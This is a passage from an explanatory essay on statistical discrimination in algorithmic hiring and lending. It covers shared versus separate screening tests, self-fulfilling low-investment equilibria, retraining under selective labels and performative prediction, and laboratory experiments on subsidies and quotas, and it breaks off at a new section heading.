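If the employers share a test, a second application produces the same result as the first. Investing is still worth 80 when employers are lenient and 40 when they are strict, so both equilibria remain. If each employer instead runs its own test, with independent errors, a qualified person facing the strict standard passes at least one of the two tests 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64), and an unqualified person never does. Under the lenient standard, a qualified person always gets a job, but an unqualified one now has two chances to get an unclear result and succeeds 36% of the time. So investing is worth 64 under either standard.

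The low equilibrium therefore disappears. With 64% of people qualified, employers prefer to be lenient whatever they believed at the start. Qualified applicants are more likely to have another offer and turn the job down, which reduces the benefit of leniency, but employers still do slightly better by being lenient. The high equilibrium disappears too. Under separate tests 64% of people invest, compared with 80% in the better equilibrium under a shared test.

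Real tests would lie somewhere in between. If the second test repeats the first result some of the time and is independent otherwise, the low equilibrium in this example survives only when repeats happen more than about 71% of the time.

This comparison depends on whether employers share test results, which is different from sharing a belief. Employers who test separately may all distrust the same group, as they do in Coate and Loury's model, but a second application still helps because a clear pass overrides the distrust. If no result were good enough to override it, separate tests would not help.

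A single screener could also run both tests and combine the results. Hedden and Raghavan call this ensembling, and it is one of their main arguments in defence of shared screening. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged the separate firms' estimates chose better candidates than the separate firms did, and both did better than a shared algorithm with only one estimate. The running example also supports their argument. Only qualified people pass a test and only unqualified people fail one, so applicants are in doubt only if both results are unclear, which happens to 36% of the qualified and 4% of the unqualified. Investing is then worth 64 under a strict standard and 96 under a lenient one. Employers would choose the lenient standard in either case, and 96% of people would invest.

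The harm from sharing in this extension therefore comes from discarding a second opinion. A shared screener could avoid this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that it would, because collecting the extra data costs money and combining the views of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of buying an algorithm.

### Two gates in a row

Sometimes a person has to be accepted twice. The nineteen-year-old might have to get into a college before any employer will consider her, so a rejection at either stage would keep her from getting the job.

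When the college and the employer are both strict, sharing a test helps qualified people, because anyone who passes once passes both times. Investing is then worth 40. If the two test separately, a qualified person has to pass twice. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the share of people who invest also falls to 16%.

When both gates are lenient, the comparison reverses. Qualified people always get through, while an unqualified person gets through a shared test 20% of the time and two separate tests only 4% of the time. The table gives the return to investing in each case:

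| | Strict, shared test | Strict, separate tests | Lenient, shared test | Lenient, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applications, one offer needed | 40 | 64 | 80 | 64 |
| Two gates, both needed | 40 | 16 | 80 | 96 |

The second row compares only returns and does not show that employers would keep to these standards. In the example, everyone who gets past a strict college is qualified, so an employer who knew this would have no reason to be strict too. The figure of 16 applies if the employer is strict anyway, perhaps because a rule requires it or because its software doesn't account for how the college screens.

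Concentration can therefore keep a group in the low equilibrium or help it leave. A gatekeeper that adjusts only to current applicants will keep the group there, whatever its market share, while one that takes into account how the group will respond can help it leave. Sharing a single test makes a strict standard more discouraging when people have several chances and need only one success, but less discouraging when they must pass several screenings in turn.

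### The argument about exclusion

The best-known objection to shared screening comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argue that it is unfair to shut the same people out of a whole market, even if the algorithm is accurate overall. A single employer who rejects someone for a foolish reason does that person little harm, since other employers will probably not share it, but when every employer uses a program that applies the same foolish reason, the person has nowhere else to apply. This objection does not depend on training or the quality of hires, and it holds even if the people affected have nothing else in common, such as race or sex. Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring or lending in an entire sector.

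*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which Creel co-wrote, describes the problem as severe bottlenecks, narrow points that people must pass through to reach many of the things they value. It argues that such bottlenecks are likely because few organisations have the resources to build their own screening systems.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under separate screening, someone could be among those ten even if every firm ranked her second, because each firm might prefer a different person. When firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, since the runner-up at the first may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They accept that more people would find work under separate screening if each firm hired everybody above a fixed score, but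 point out that this amounts to assuming more jobs.

Creel's later work on résumé screening emphasizes whether a human ever considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They concede that an interview can give a candidate confidence and practice. This may matter more here than in their argument, because a person who has been interviewed has some evidence that training could be worthwhile, while someone whom software always rejects has none.

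They also doubt that sharing makes a whole group more likely to be shut out. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one of them guarantees that a group will suffer, while a mixture of algorithms with different biases might leave each group some openings. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude an entire group, but a mixture still might, through an unlucky combination of rankings. This argument is reasonable when biases vary from one algorithm to another. With a self-fulfilling belief, all the screeners distrust the same group, so a mixture offers it less protection.

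Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm can even increase candidates' agency by making their effort count for more, as long as the algorithm responds to things they can change. A candidate who moved up a shared ranking would benefit at every firm, whereas someone who moves up every separate ranking can still be left without a job.

But an algorithm that rewards effort can still reward it too little. The test in the running example responds to training, yet the low equilibrium persists because the strict standard halves the value of training. Showing that a shared algorithm is harmless in this respect would require showing how much training improves an applicant's chances, and for which applicants.

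Hedden and Raghavan make the stronger point that separate screening favors richer people, because extra applications help much more when each one gets a fresh judgment, and richer people can afford more of them. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a US college application service, showing that students who submitted 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. In the running example, someone who can make only one application gains nothing from separate tests and may still face a return of 40, while someone who can make two faces a return of 64. Separate screening could move one group out of the low equilibrium and leave a poorer group in it.

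A shared test may also encourage people to game it, because everyone has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which a trick that works on one test does nothing for the others, while real skill helps a little on all of them. Using several tests then favours real skill, as long as people cannot pick one employer and learn to beat its test. Gaming would also hinder a gatekeeper trying to lead people out of the low equilibrium, since leniency helps only if people respond by becoming qualified.

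### When the number of jobs is fixed

The running example has no limit on jobs, so it can't be used to answer Hedden and Raghavan's argument from counting. They think such limits are widespread, and they extend the argument to colleges, which have a fixed number of places, and roughly to lending, because lenders have limited money. The argument is weaker for lending, since a bank that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money.

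Suppose there are 30 vacancies for every 100 applicants, all from one group. If employers are strict, 40% invest as before, 16 people get jobs and 14 vacancies stay empty. If employers also accept people with unclear results, they can fill every vacancy. Half of the applicants then invest, 20 of them pass and get jobs, and the other 10 jobs go to a quarter of the people with unclear results. The limit on vacancies lowers investment in the better equilibrium from 80% to 50%. If employers would rather hire a doubtful applicant than leave a job empty, as Peng and Garg assume, the low equilibrium disappears, because the hiring standard then depends on the number of vacancies, not on employers' beliefs.

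But employers' beliefs matter again when two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 100 jobs, and each has one test result. Employers hire everyone who passes, then fill the remaining jobs from applicants with unclear results. If they expect 80% of group A and 40% of group B to be qualified, they will favor group A applicants when results are unclear. They hire everyone in group A with an unclear result and no one in group B with one. Group A therefore faces a lenient standard and group B a strict one. Under these standards, 80% of group A and 40% of group B invest in becoming qualified, so both beliefs are correct. Group A gets 84 of the jobs and group B gets the other 16.

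If employers treated the groups alike, about 62% of each would invest and each would get 50 jobs. The total number of people without work would be the same, as Hedden and Raghavan say. But group A would have 34 fewer jobs, and employers would get about 92 qualified people among their 100 hires instead of 96. In the original example, everyone preferred the high equilibrium, but when jobs are limited, the favoured group and the employers may both have reasons to keep the unequal outcome. A gatekeeper that anticipated how applicants would respond could choose that outcome because it is more profitable.

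Separate tests would still help group B. If everyone applied to two employers with independent tests, a strict standard alone would make investing worth 64, so 64% of group B would invest. Employers would still prefer group A when filling the jobs left after hiring everyone who passed, and about 70% of group A would invest. Group B would get about 41 of the 100 jobs instead of 16.

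## When the algorithm learns from its own decisions

In the examples so far, employers knew what share of a group was qualified. A screening program has to estimate that share from records, and selective feedback leaves those records incomplete. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Developers often retrain their programs on newer records, but whether this corrects an overly pessimistic estimate for a group depends on why the estimate is low.

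### False beliefs and true ones

Suppose the employers in the running example believe that 40% of a group is qualified. They set a strict standard, hiring people who pass the test and rejecting everyone with an unclear result. The belief is false in Northtown, where 60% of the group is qualified and the current applicants all trained before the employers set their standard. In Southtown the belief is true, because the standard makes training worthwhile for only 40% of people.

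The employers' hires look equally good in both towns. Only qualified people pass, so every hire turns out well and nothing in their performance suggests that the standard is wrong. The employers need to know how people with unclear results would do. If 40% of the group is qualified, 67% of the people with unclear results are qualified, but the employers need 71% to break even. Suppose they now hire some of these people at random, as a trial.

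| | Northtown (false belief) | Southtown (true belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that employers think is qualified | 40% | 40% |
| Share that is qualified | 60% | 40% |
| Qualified trial hires, as employers expect | 67% | 67% |
| Qualified trial hires, as it turns out | 82% | 67% |

In Northtown, the trial shows employers that their belief is wrong, which gives them good reason to become lenient. In Southtown, it confirms their belief because trial hires there lose an average of 0.17 each. A larger trial would measure this loss more precisely but would still confirm the belief.

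Southtown needs a change that people can see before they decide whether to train. Suppose its employers announce well in advance that they will accept a random share of unclear results. This affects training just as a lenient gatekeeper with the same share of openings would, so the tipping point is again about 14%. If the employers accept 20%, 73% of the trial hires are qualified, which is enough for the employers to then accept all unclear results. If they made the same hires without warning, nobody would have trained in response.

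Northtown can also become like Southtown once younger people there respond to the strict standard. After that, a trial would no longer expose the mistake.

An alert employer in Northtown might notice its mistake without a trial, because 24% of applicants pass the test when 60% of the group is qualified, and the employer expects only 16%. But it can only draw the right conclusion if it knows how often qualified members of this group pass, since the pass rate would also be 24% if 40% of the group were qualified and 60% of those people passed. A false belief is therefore most likely to last when the screener is unsure how to interpret a group's results.

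Economists have seldom checked whether the beliefs behind discrimination are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading journals. Eleven discussed the possibility of inaccurate beliefs, and only five tested for them.

Bohren and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 589 people took a 50-question maths quiz and 577 others, acting as employers, saw their profiles and made wage offers. The employers expected Indians to do much better than Americans, and women only slightly worse than men. In fact, Indians and Americans did equally well, and women did considerably worse than men. After the researchers told the employers the true averages, their offers reflected those averages more closely, so Americans faced less discrimination and women faced more. The workers had already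 taken the quiz, so the offers could not affect their scores. In Southtown, employers who learned the true average would only find that they had been right.

### Stable is not the same as best

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the framework. Each model θ produces its own population, D(θ), because people respond to it once it is in use. There are then two things a developer might look for:

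stable model: θ_S has the lowest loss of all models on D(θ_S)

best model: θ_B has the lowest loss when each model θ is judged on its own D(θ)

Here the loss is whatever the developer wants to minimize, such as prediction errors or forgone profit. Retraining a stable model changes nothing, because it already fits the population it has produced. But a different model might have produced a different population and had a much lower loss on it.

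In the running example, with profit as the measure, the strict standard with 40% qualified and the lenient standard with 80% qualified are both stable, but only the lenient one is best. An employer that sees the true share of qualified people after each round and retrains on it reaches one of these outcomes in a single step. It reaches 80% if its initial belief is just above the break-even point of 5/11, and 40% if its belief is just below. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) warns that stable models can be far worse than the best one, and proposes a correction meant to steer retraining toward the best model.

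Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining settles on a stable model if people's response is mild enough. The condition is

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε measures how far the population shifts when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves. Each round of retraining then brings any two starting models closer together, so all of them end up at the same stable model.

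The condition excludes any market with two equilibria. In the running example, beliefs of 45% and 46% lead to populations 40 points apart. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, points out that performative prediction assumes a smooth response, whereas other models derive the response from what people stand to gain. Assuming a smooth response is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out the sudden change in incentives that sustains a low-investment equilibrium.

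The choice of loss also affects the outcome. If a developer cares only about prediction errors, a group in which nobody is qualified is ideal, since the program can reject everyone and never be wrong. A model that minimizes this loss may therefore be bad for applicants.

### Retraining on accepted applicants only

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the developer sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining can then fail badly even if nobody responds to the model.

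In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type, 10% are of another, and all of them have good outcomes. The model has a single weight, which can only favour the rarer type. A developer who saw everyone's outcomes would set the weight to zero and accept everybody. But with any positive weight, the model rejects the common type. The developer then sees only the rarer type doing well, and retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. The example is artificial, since most models could adjust in more than one way, but it proves that no general limit on the error can be smaller than the full range of possible models.

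Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses rejected applicants' applications, which the developer does have, along with upper and lower limits on each applicant's chance of a good outcome. The program trains against the worst case within those limits. They prove that this keeps the program within a bounded distance of the stable model, and that the distance shrinks as the program accepts more people or the limits get tighter. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to retraining with complete records.

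That would help in Northtown but not in Southtown, where complete records show that 40% of the group is qualified. A method that perfectly imitates those records will keep the strict standard there.

### When people respond and the screener sees everyone

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, study retraining without selective feedback. They extend Coate and Loury's model to applicants with many characteristics, and assume that the institution knows how often any rule would accept qualified and unqualified members of each group. In each round, people invest if they expect a net gain under the current rule, and the institution then adopts the most profitable rule for the resulting population.

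If a single rule identifies qualified people perfectly in every group, only one equilibrium has any investment, and its investment is as high as possible. Problems arise when each group needs a different rule. For example, referees may describe equally able men and women in different terms, so a rule that is accurate for men's references would be inaccurate for women's.

Suppose the rule that judges group A perfectly misjudges a fifth of the qualified and a fifth of the unqualified people in group B, and the rule that judges group B perfectly makes the same errors with group A. The groups are equal in size, the job is worth 80, and the cost of investing runs from 0 to 100, as before. Under group A's rule, 80% of group A invest. In group B, investing raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 80%, so 48% invest. If the employer gains more from a good hire than it loses from a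 bad one, the most profitable single rule is the one that suits the group with more qualified people, so whichever group starts ahead stays ahead. An equilibrium that treats the groups equally also exists, but the slightest difference between them upsets it.

If a bad hire costs the employer more than a good hire earns it, retraining never settles on one rule. The employer cares most about avoiding unqualified people, so it adopts the rule that suits group B, the group with more of them. Group B's investment then rises to 80% and group A's falls to 48%. The next round of retraining reverses the change, so an auditor would find a different group at a disadvantage each time. Simulations based on credit scores also produced a cycle in one case, although Liu and colleagues caution that their assumptions may not suit real lending.

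Giving each group its own rule solves the problem if a perfect rule exists for each. Otherwise, it can leave a group worse off, because the group may settle into a low-investment equilibrium that a joint rule would have prevented.

The institution in this model always reacts to the latest population. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) instead considers an institution that commits to a rule before people act. The paper's example is a court that wants to minimize crime, but its model can also describe a decision to acquire skills. Groups differ in their opportunities, such as legal work, but the evidence is equally informative about everyone.

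The court deters the most crime by requiring the same strength of evidence for every group, even if crime rates differ between groups and would help it guess who is guilty. A person can change the evidence about their own conduct but not their group's crime rate. Deterrence is strongest at one threshold of evidence, so raising or lowering it because of a group's crime rate weakens deterrence. This matches the finding for hiring that the return to investing peaks at a single passing score.

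An employer wants to maximize profit, not the number of qualified people, so it might choose a different standard even if it could commit to one. Still, the comparison shows what ordinary retraining gives up. If a developer refits a program to each group's latest record, its decisions will depend on that record, whatever the developer promised beforehand. Jung and colleagues' result also needs extra conditions if the evidence is more reliable for some groups than for others.

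### When the screener has too little data

Other models explain lasting discrimination without relying on applicants' choices. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020), many firms hire in sequence, one worker each. Workers' characteristics predict skill differently in each group, and firms have to learn these relationships from past hires. Each firm picks whoever looks best on the evidence so far.

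The groups are equally skilled on average, but early records may by chance make the minority look less skilled than it is. Firms then rarely hire from the minority, so they gain few records that could correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. They measure how much skill firms lose in total by not knowing how to judge applicants. When the groups are equal in size, this loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so 100 times as many hires produce about ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per hire. When the groups are unequal in size, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the average loss per hire does not fall toward zero.

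None of these firms has a reason to experiment, because each hires only once and what it learns benefits others. A supplier that screens for thousands of employers over many years would benefit from what it learned, which is an argument for large gatekeepers. But its clients would still bear the cost of the trial hires.

In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi add that records go out of date. In their model, a firm judges members of a group more accurately if it has recently hired many of them. When the firm is unsure, it treats everyone in the group as close to average, which is not good enough to be hired. It then hires fewer of them, and its judgment becomes even less accurate. They prove that if the firm is selective but not too selective, there is a threshold of initial accuracy. A group that starts above the threshold settles at a steady rate of hiring,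 while an otherwise identical group that starts just below it ends up with no hires. The threshold is higher for smaller groups.

A simulation with an ordinary statistical model showed the same split. The firm saw 5,000 applicants per round and aimed to hire 30%. After 100 rounds, it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25%, depending on how much data it started with and on chance. Baek and Makhdoumi note that much of this effect comes from a standard technique that pulls estimates towards zero when data are scarce. A program that gave unfamiliar applicants optimistic estimates would behave differently.

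In an extension, applicants can work to improve their skills. If improving is hard enough, the same two outcomes remain. As the firm gets worse at judging a group's members, their effort falls towards zero, so a group that began with equal ability ends up less skilled. This is how Northtown becomes Southtown, and it starts because the firm knows too little about the group, even though it has no low opinion of it.

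Selective feedback does not always make an early disadvantage permanent. In Onuchic's model, a firm gives a task to worker A because A looks slightly more promising than worker B. If the firm learns from rare successes, its opinion of A declines while it waits for one, and B soon gets a turn. If it learns from rare failures, its opinion of A keeps improving until A fails, so B may wait a very long time. Lending seems closer to learning from failures, since each month without a missed payment makes the lender more confident in its existing borrowers.

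### Hiring people in order to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides the best evidence on a practical remedy for false beliefs. It uses data on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company between 2016 and 2019. Human recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

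Li and colleagues built two programs to choose whom to interview. Both used the records of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The conventional program simply picked the people with the highest predictions. The exploring program added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus is largest for applicants whose backgrounds are unusual in the existing records, and it shrinks as the program gets data on more people like them. Li and colleagues then ran both programs on the applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating each program after every 100 applicants.

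| | Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs did much better than the recruiters by this measure. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected was almost six times as high with the exploring program as with the conventional one, and any loss of quality was too small to detect reliably. This suggests the conventional program overlooked many people the company would have hired. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring program, the share fell to 14%, which was still above the recruiters'.

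The programs weren't tested in live trials, and they often chose people whom the recruiters had rejected, so Li and colleagues had to estimate those people's chances from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't show. To check, they compared recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters probably weren't spotting hidden weaknesses. A harder problem is that "quality" here means the company's own decision to hire, which may itself be biased. Too few people had performance ratings to show whether it was.

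The study also doesn't show a program correcting its beliefs over time, since neither program showed any sign of learning during the 16 months. This may be because the period was short and the programs could only add the outcomes of people whom recruiters had also interviewed. In a separate simulation by Li and colleagues, in which applicants' quality changed, exploring programs were better at detecting the change. That could matter in Southtown after a change in the standard, because a program that never tries out applicants it is unsure about might fail to detect that more of them had trained.

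Exploration cannot reach people who never apply. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, points out that a missing application may mean that the person never saw the job, expected to be rejected, wasn't interested or wasn't suitable. If the nineteen-year-old gives up on office work, the program will have no record of her decision.

### Pooling records across employers

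A shared supplier can combine the records of many employers, which should help it find errors sooner. But one unlucky set of records can then mislead every employer.

Northtown illustrates both effects. Of its people with unclear results, 82% are qualified, and employers need 71%. Suppose ten employers each hire ten of these people, then permanently adopt a lenient standard if at least eight turn out well and a strict one otherwise. Each employer has about a 27% chance of wrongly choosing the strict standard. If the ten pool their 100 hires, the chance of a wrong choice is below 1%, but a wrong choice would then apply at all ten firms, and none would collect the records needed to discover it. If they learn separately, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about two in a million. Employers could get most of both advantages by judging separately at first and comparing their results later.

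The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model share all their records, but perpetual underestimation still happens. The researchers say that sharing only some of the records would make it worse, because learning would be slower. The firms lack variety in how they act on the records, since all of them read the same data in the same way.

Pooling does better in Baek and Makhdoumi's model. If ten firms with separate applicants combined their records, each group would effectively be ten times as large, and larger groups can recover from a less accurate start. A program might also learn something about one group from the others. If that keeps its errors below the critical threshold, every group reaches the steady rate. Otherwise, a group can still get stuck, though at a low rate of hiring instead of none.

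Models from the same supplier can still differ in whom they accept. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant was acceptable to at least one. Some employer could therefore, in principle, have discovered how each applicant would perform. But the average applicant in that sample had applied to positions covered by only 1.23 models.

Pooling has a different effect when beliefs are true. Suppose one of ten equal-sized towns is in the high-investment equilibrium and the other nine are in the low one. A supplier that combines their records without distinguishing between towns will estimate that 44% of the group is qualified. That is just below the break-even point, so the supplier applies the strict standard everywhere, and investment in the successful town falls from 80% to 40%. If two towns had started in the high equilibrium, the estimate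 would have been 48%, the supplier would have been lenient everywhere, and all ten towns would have reached 80%. If a bad hire cost more, it would take more successful towns to raise investment in the rest.

Research on several institutions learning at once does not settle what effect pooling would have. In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe results in which several decision-makers retrain on a population they all influence. Under suitable conditions the process converges to a stable point, but that point need not be a good one. Valdrighi and colleagues study a single decision-maker. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare pooled with separate learning when outcomes are observed selectively and applicants also decide whether to invest.

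A supplier that kept the ten towns' records separate could see that more people train where the standard is lenient, which no amount of data from a single strict town can show. The towns might differ in other ways, so changing the standard in some of them and tracking the results would give more reliable evidence. Once the supplier applies one standard everywhere, it can no longer compare strict towns with lenient ones.

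## Laboratory and online experiments

An experimenter can put similar people under different standards and count how many invest, which a supplier with one standard for every town cannot do. Four sets of experiments come close to the theory, and each tests some of the last three conditions set out at the start. Condition 3 is that people perceive the standard and change their investment. Condition 4 is that this change goes towards the screener's belief, and condition 5 is that the screener's learning does not undo the result.

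### Firms and workers in the same room

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, had people play both sides of the market. The 268 participants, at the University of California, Irvine, were either workers or firms for a session of about an hour. Each worker also had a colour, green or purple, which stood in for race or sex. In every round, the computer paired workers and firms at random. The worker decided whether to pay for training, and the firm, which could see the worker's colour, decided at the same time whether to hire. With training at its normal cost of 200 tokens, they earned the following amounts, in tokens worth one US cent each:

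| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not train | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

A worker gains from training only if they have at least a two-thirds chance of getting hired, and a firm gains from hiring only if the worker has at least a two-thirds chance of having trained. So there is a good equilibrium, in which workers train and firms hire, and a bad one, in which neither happens.

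Unlike Coate and Loury's model, the game has no test. A worker who trains cannot prove it, and her training does not affect whether this firm hires her. A lower chance of a job therefore always makes training less worthwhile, so the incentives in condition 4 are built into the game. The experiment can still show whether people follow those incentives, and whether firms and workers escape low hiring and low training.

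Each session had four stages. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers 600 tokens, more than they could gain from it whatever the firms did. For the next ten, it cost everyone 200. In the third stage, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, in one of three versions: 200 tokens for ten rounds, 900 tokens for ten rounds, or 200 tokens for twenty rounds. The last ten rounds had no subsidy. The 200-token subsidy made hiring a purple worker worthwhile if she had at least an even chance of having trained, and the 900-token subsidy made it worthwhile regardless. Throughout, everyone could see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired, averaged over all rounds so far.

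Each cell in the table shows the percentage of workers who trained, followed by the percentage whom firms hired.

| Subsidy | Workers | Unequal costs | Equal costs | With subsidy | After subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Green | 90 / 91 | 86 / 89 | 76 / 73 | 80 / 72 |
| | Purple | 7 / 14 | 50 / 52 | 65 / 70 | 48 / 42 |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Green | 92 / 90 | 89 / 90 | 78 / 72 | 83 / 78 |
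| | Purple | 14 / 17 | 58 / 54 | 69 / 86 | 59 / 52 |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Green | 88 / 84 | 83 / 83 | 74 / 69 | 80 / 71 |
| | Purple | 5 / 10 | 75 / 63 | 88 / 85 | 67 / 63 |

Once costs were equal, green and purple workers differed only in their history, but firms still hired purple workers 20 to 37 percentage points less often. Purple workers also trained less, although in the twenty-round version that gap was small enough to be due to chance. A disadvantage can therefore continue after its cause is removed, at least for a while.

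Purple workers had not settled into the bad equilibrium, though. In the equal-cost stage, 27% of them trained in every round, only 12% never trained, and the rest trained in some rounds. This looks more like a group partway between two equilibria than coordination on the inefficient outcome, which is how Dianat and colleagues describe it. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether purple workers would eventually have stopped training or caught up with the other group.

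The subsidies closed most of the gap while they lasted. When they ended, the share of purple workers firms hired fell from 70% to 42%, from 86% to 52%, and from 85% to 63% in the three versions. The hiring gap between the colours was somewhat smaller than before the subsidies, but only because firms were now hiring fewer green workers. Purple workers were no more likely to be hired than before the subsidies in any of the versions.

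### Why the firms went back

In each round, participants also guessed what the other player would do and could earn money for accuracy. Their choices were the best response to their stated beliefs in 85% of cases. Firms' beliefs about purple workers improved after the first stage and then barely moved, even during the subsidy, when firms were mostly responding to the money. From those beliefs, Dianat and colleagues calculated that, without a subsidy, firms in the subsidy stage would have hired purple workers 42% of the time in the small-subsidy treatment, 47% in the large and 67% in the long.

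Sticky beliefs are only part of the explanation, however. During the two short subsidies, 65% and 69% of purple workers trained, almost exactly the two-thirds firms needed to break even. Even perfectly informed firms would have had little reason to keep hiring them once the subsidies ended.

During the long subsidy, 88% of purple workers trained, so a firm could have expected 1,456 tokens from hiring one without any subsidy, compared with 1,200 from rejecting her. Hiring still fell by 22 points when the subsidy ended. This drop is the experiment's best evidence on condition 5 because selective feedback cannot explain why the firms' beliefs were slow to change. Unlike real screeners, each firm learned after every round whether its worker had trained, even if it had rejected her.

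The on-screen averages may have contributed, since they weighted the earliest rounds as heavily as the latest. By the end of the long subsidy, the displayed average training rate for purple workers would have been about 64%, just below the break-even point, even though the rate during the subsidy was 88%. Participants were more optimistic about purple workers than the displayed average implied, so they didn't simply copy it. A screening program that weighted old and new records equally would not make that upward adjustment.

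Dianat and colleagues find it striking that ten rounds of unequal costs created a lasting gap, but ten rounds of the 900-token subsidy, which they designed as the mirror image, didn't remove it. The two measures may not be true opposites. The higher cost discouraged purple workers directly and cut their training rate to 14%. The subsidy went to firms, so workers had to infer that firms would now hire them, and 69% trained.

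### A test of Coate and Loury's model

*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) kept the test, which could return a pass, a fail or an unclear result. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne played workers from the disadvantaged group, and a computer played the employers. In each round, students learned their training cost, a random amount between 0 and 100, and decided whether to pay it. The better job was worth 100 more than the routine one.

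One of the experiment's three versions has the same incentives as the running example, where 80% of people would invest under a lenient standard and 40% under a strict one. The students faced the strict standard. In the other two versions, the strict standard made training worth only 10, so the model predicts that 10% would invest.

For the first ten rounds, the employers' standard stayed fixed whatever the students did, which allows a simple test of conditions 3 and 4. As the model predicts, students invested more often when training was worth 40 (59% of the time) than when it was worth 10 (43%). But the response was weaker than predicted, since a return 30 higher raised investment by only 16 percentage points. Students were also more likely to invest when their own cost was low, though without the sharp cutoff in the model.

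The same results suggest that the trap may be weaker than the model implies. Students invested more often than the model predicts in every part of the experiment, by 8 to 35 percentage points. In the version that matches the running example, 63% invested in the last three of those ten rounds, while the model predicts 40%. The employer in the running example becomes lenient when about 45% invest, so it would have left the low equilibrium. Feltovich and colleagues fixed the standard that the computerized employers used, so those employers could not become lenient.

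Feltovich and colleagues point out that low expectations could wear away without any intervention if people outside the laboratory also train more than is worthwhile for them. They also offer less encouraging explanations for the extra training, such as excessive optimism, a wish to please the experimenter, or a burst of effort whenever something changes. Investment usually fell gradually towards the predicted levels over the rounds, so it is risky to count on the extra effort lasting.

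### When a quota makes training pointless

After these ten rounds, the employers had to follow a quota and give the better job to the same share of each group. Coate and Loury had shown that such a rule can backfire. In the running example, suppose 80% of the favoured group is qualified but only 20% of the other group. To meet the quota, the employer must accept everyone in the second group with an unclear result and three quarters of those who fail. An untrained person in that group then has an 80% chance of the job, and training raises it to 100%. Training is worth only 20, so 20% of the group invest, half as many as before the quota. The employer's low opinion of the group is again correct, which Coate and Loury call a patronizing equilibrium.

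The table shows how often students invested, with the model's predictions in brackets. "Favoured group" is the share of that group that was qualified, which the computer also controlled.

| Version | Before quota | During quota | After quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training worth 40, favoured group 80% | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |
| Training worth 10, favoured group 80% | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
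| Training worth 10, favoured group 40% | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |

In the version that matches the running example, investment fell by 13 points under the quota, much as Coate and Loury feared. But Feltovich and colleagues estimated how far investment would have drifted down without the quota and compared the actual figures with that estimate. They conclude that the quota had no effect in this version and raised investment in the version in the second row, even though the raw figure fell there too.

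This adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it, because every student went through the stages in the same order and no group continued without a quota for comparison. The difference between versions in the first ten rounds is stronger evidence because it doesn't require an assumption about the drift.

The two experiments so far also differ in how a guaranteed job affects the incentive to train. In the game with green and purple workers, a trained worker earns more in the job than an untrained one, so a guaranteed job makes training worthwhile. In Coate and Loury's model, the job is worth the same to both, and a worker who is sure to get it has no reason to train. Most real jobs probably lie in between. A bookkeeping course may help the nineteen-year-old get hired and later earn a promotion.

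### Borrowers who live down to their score

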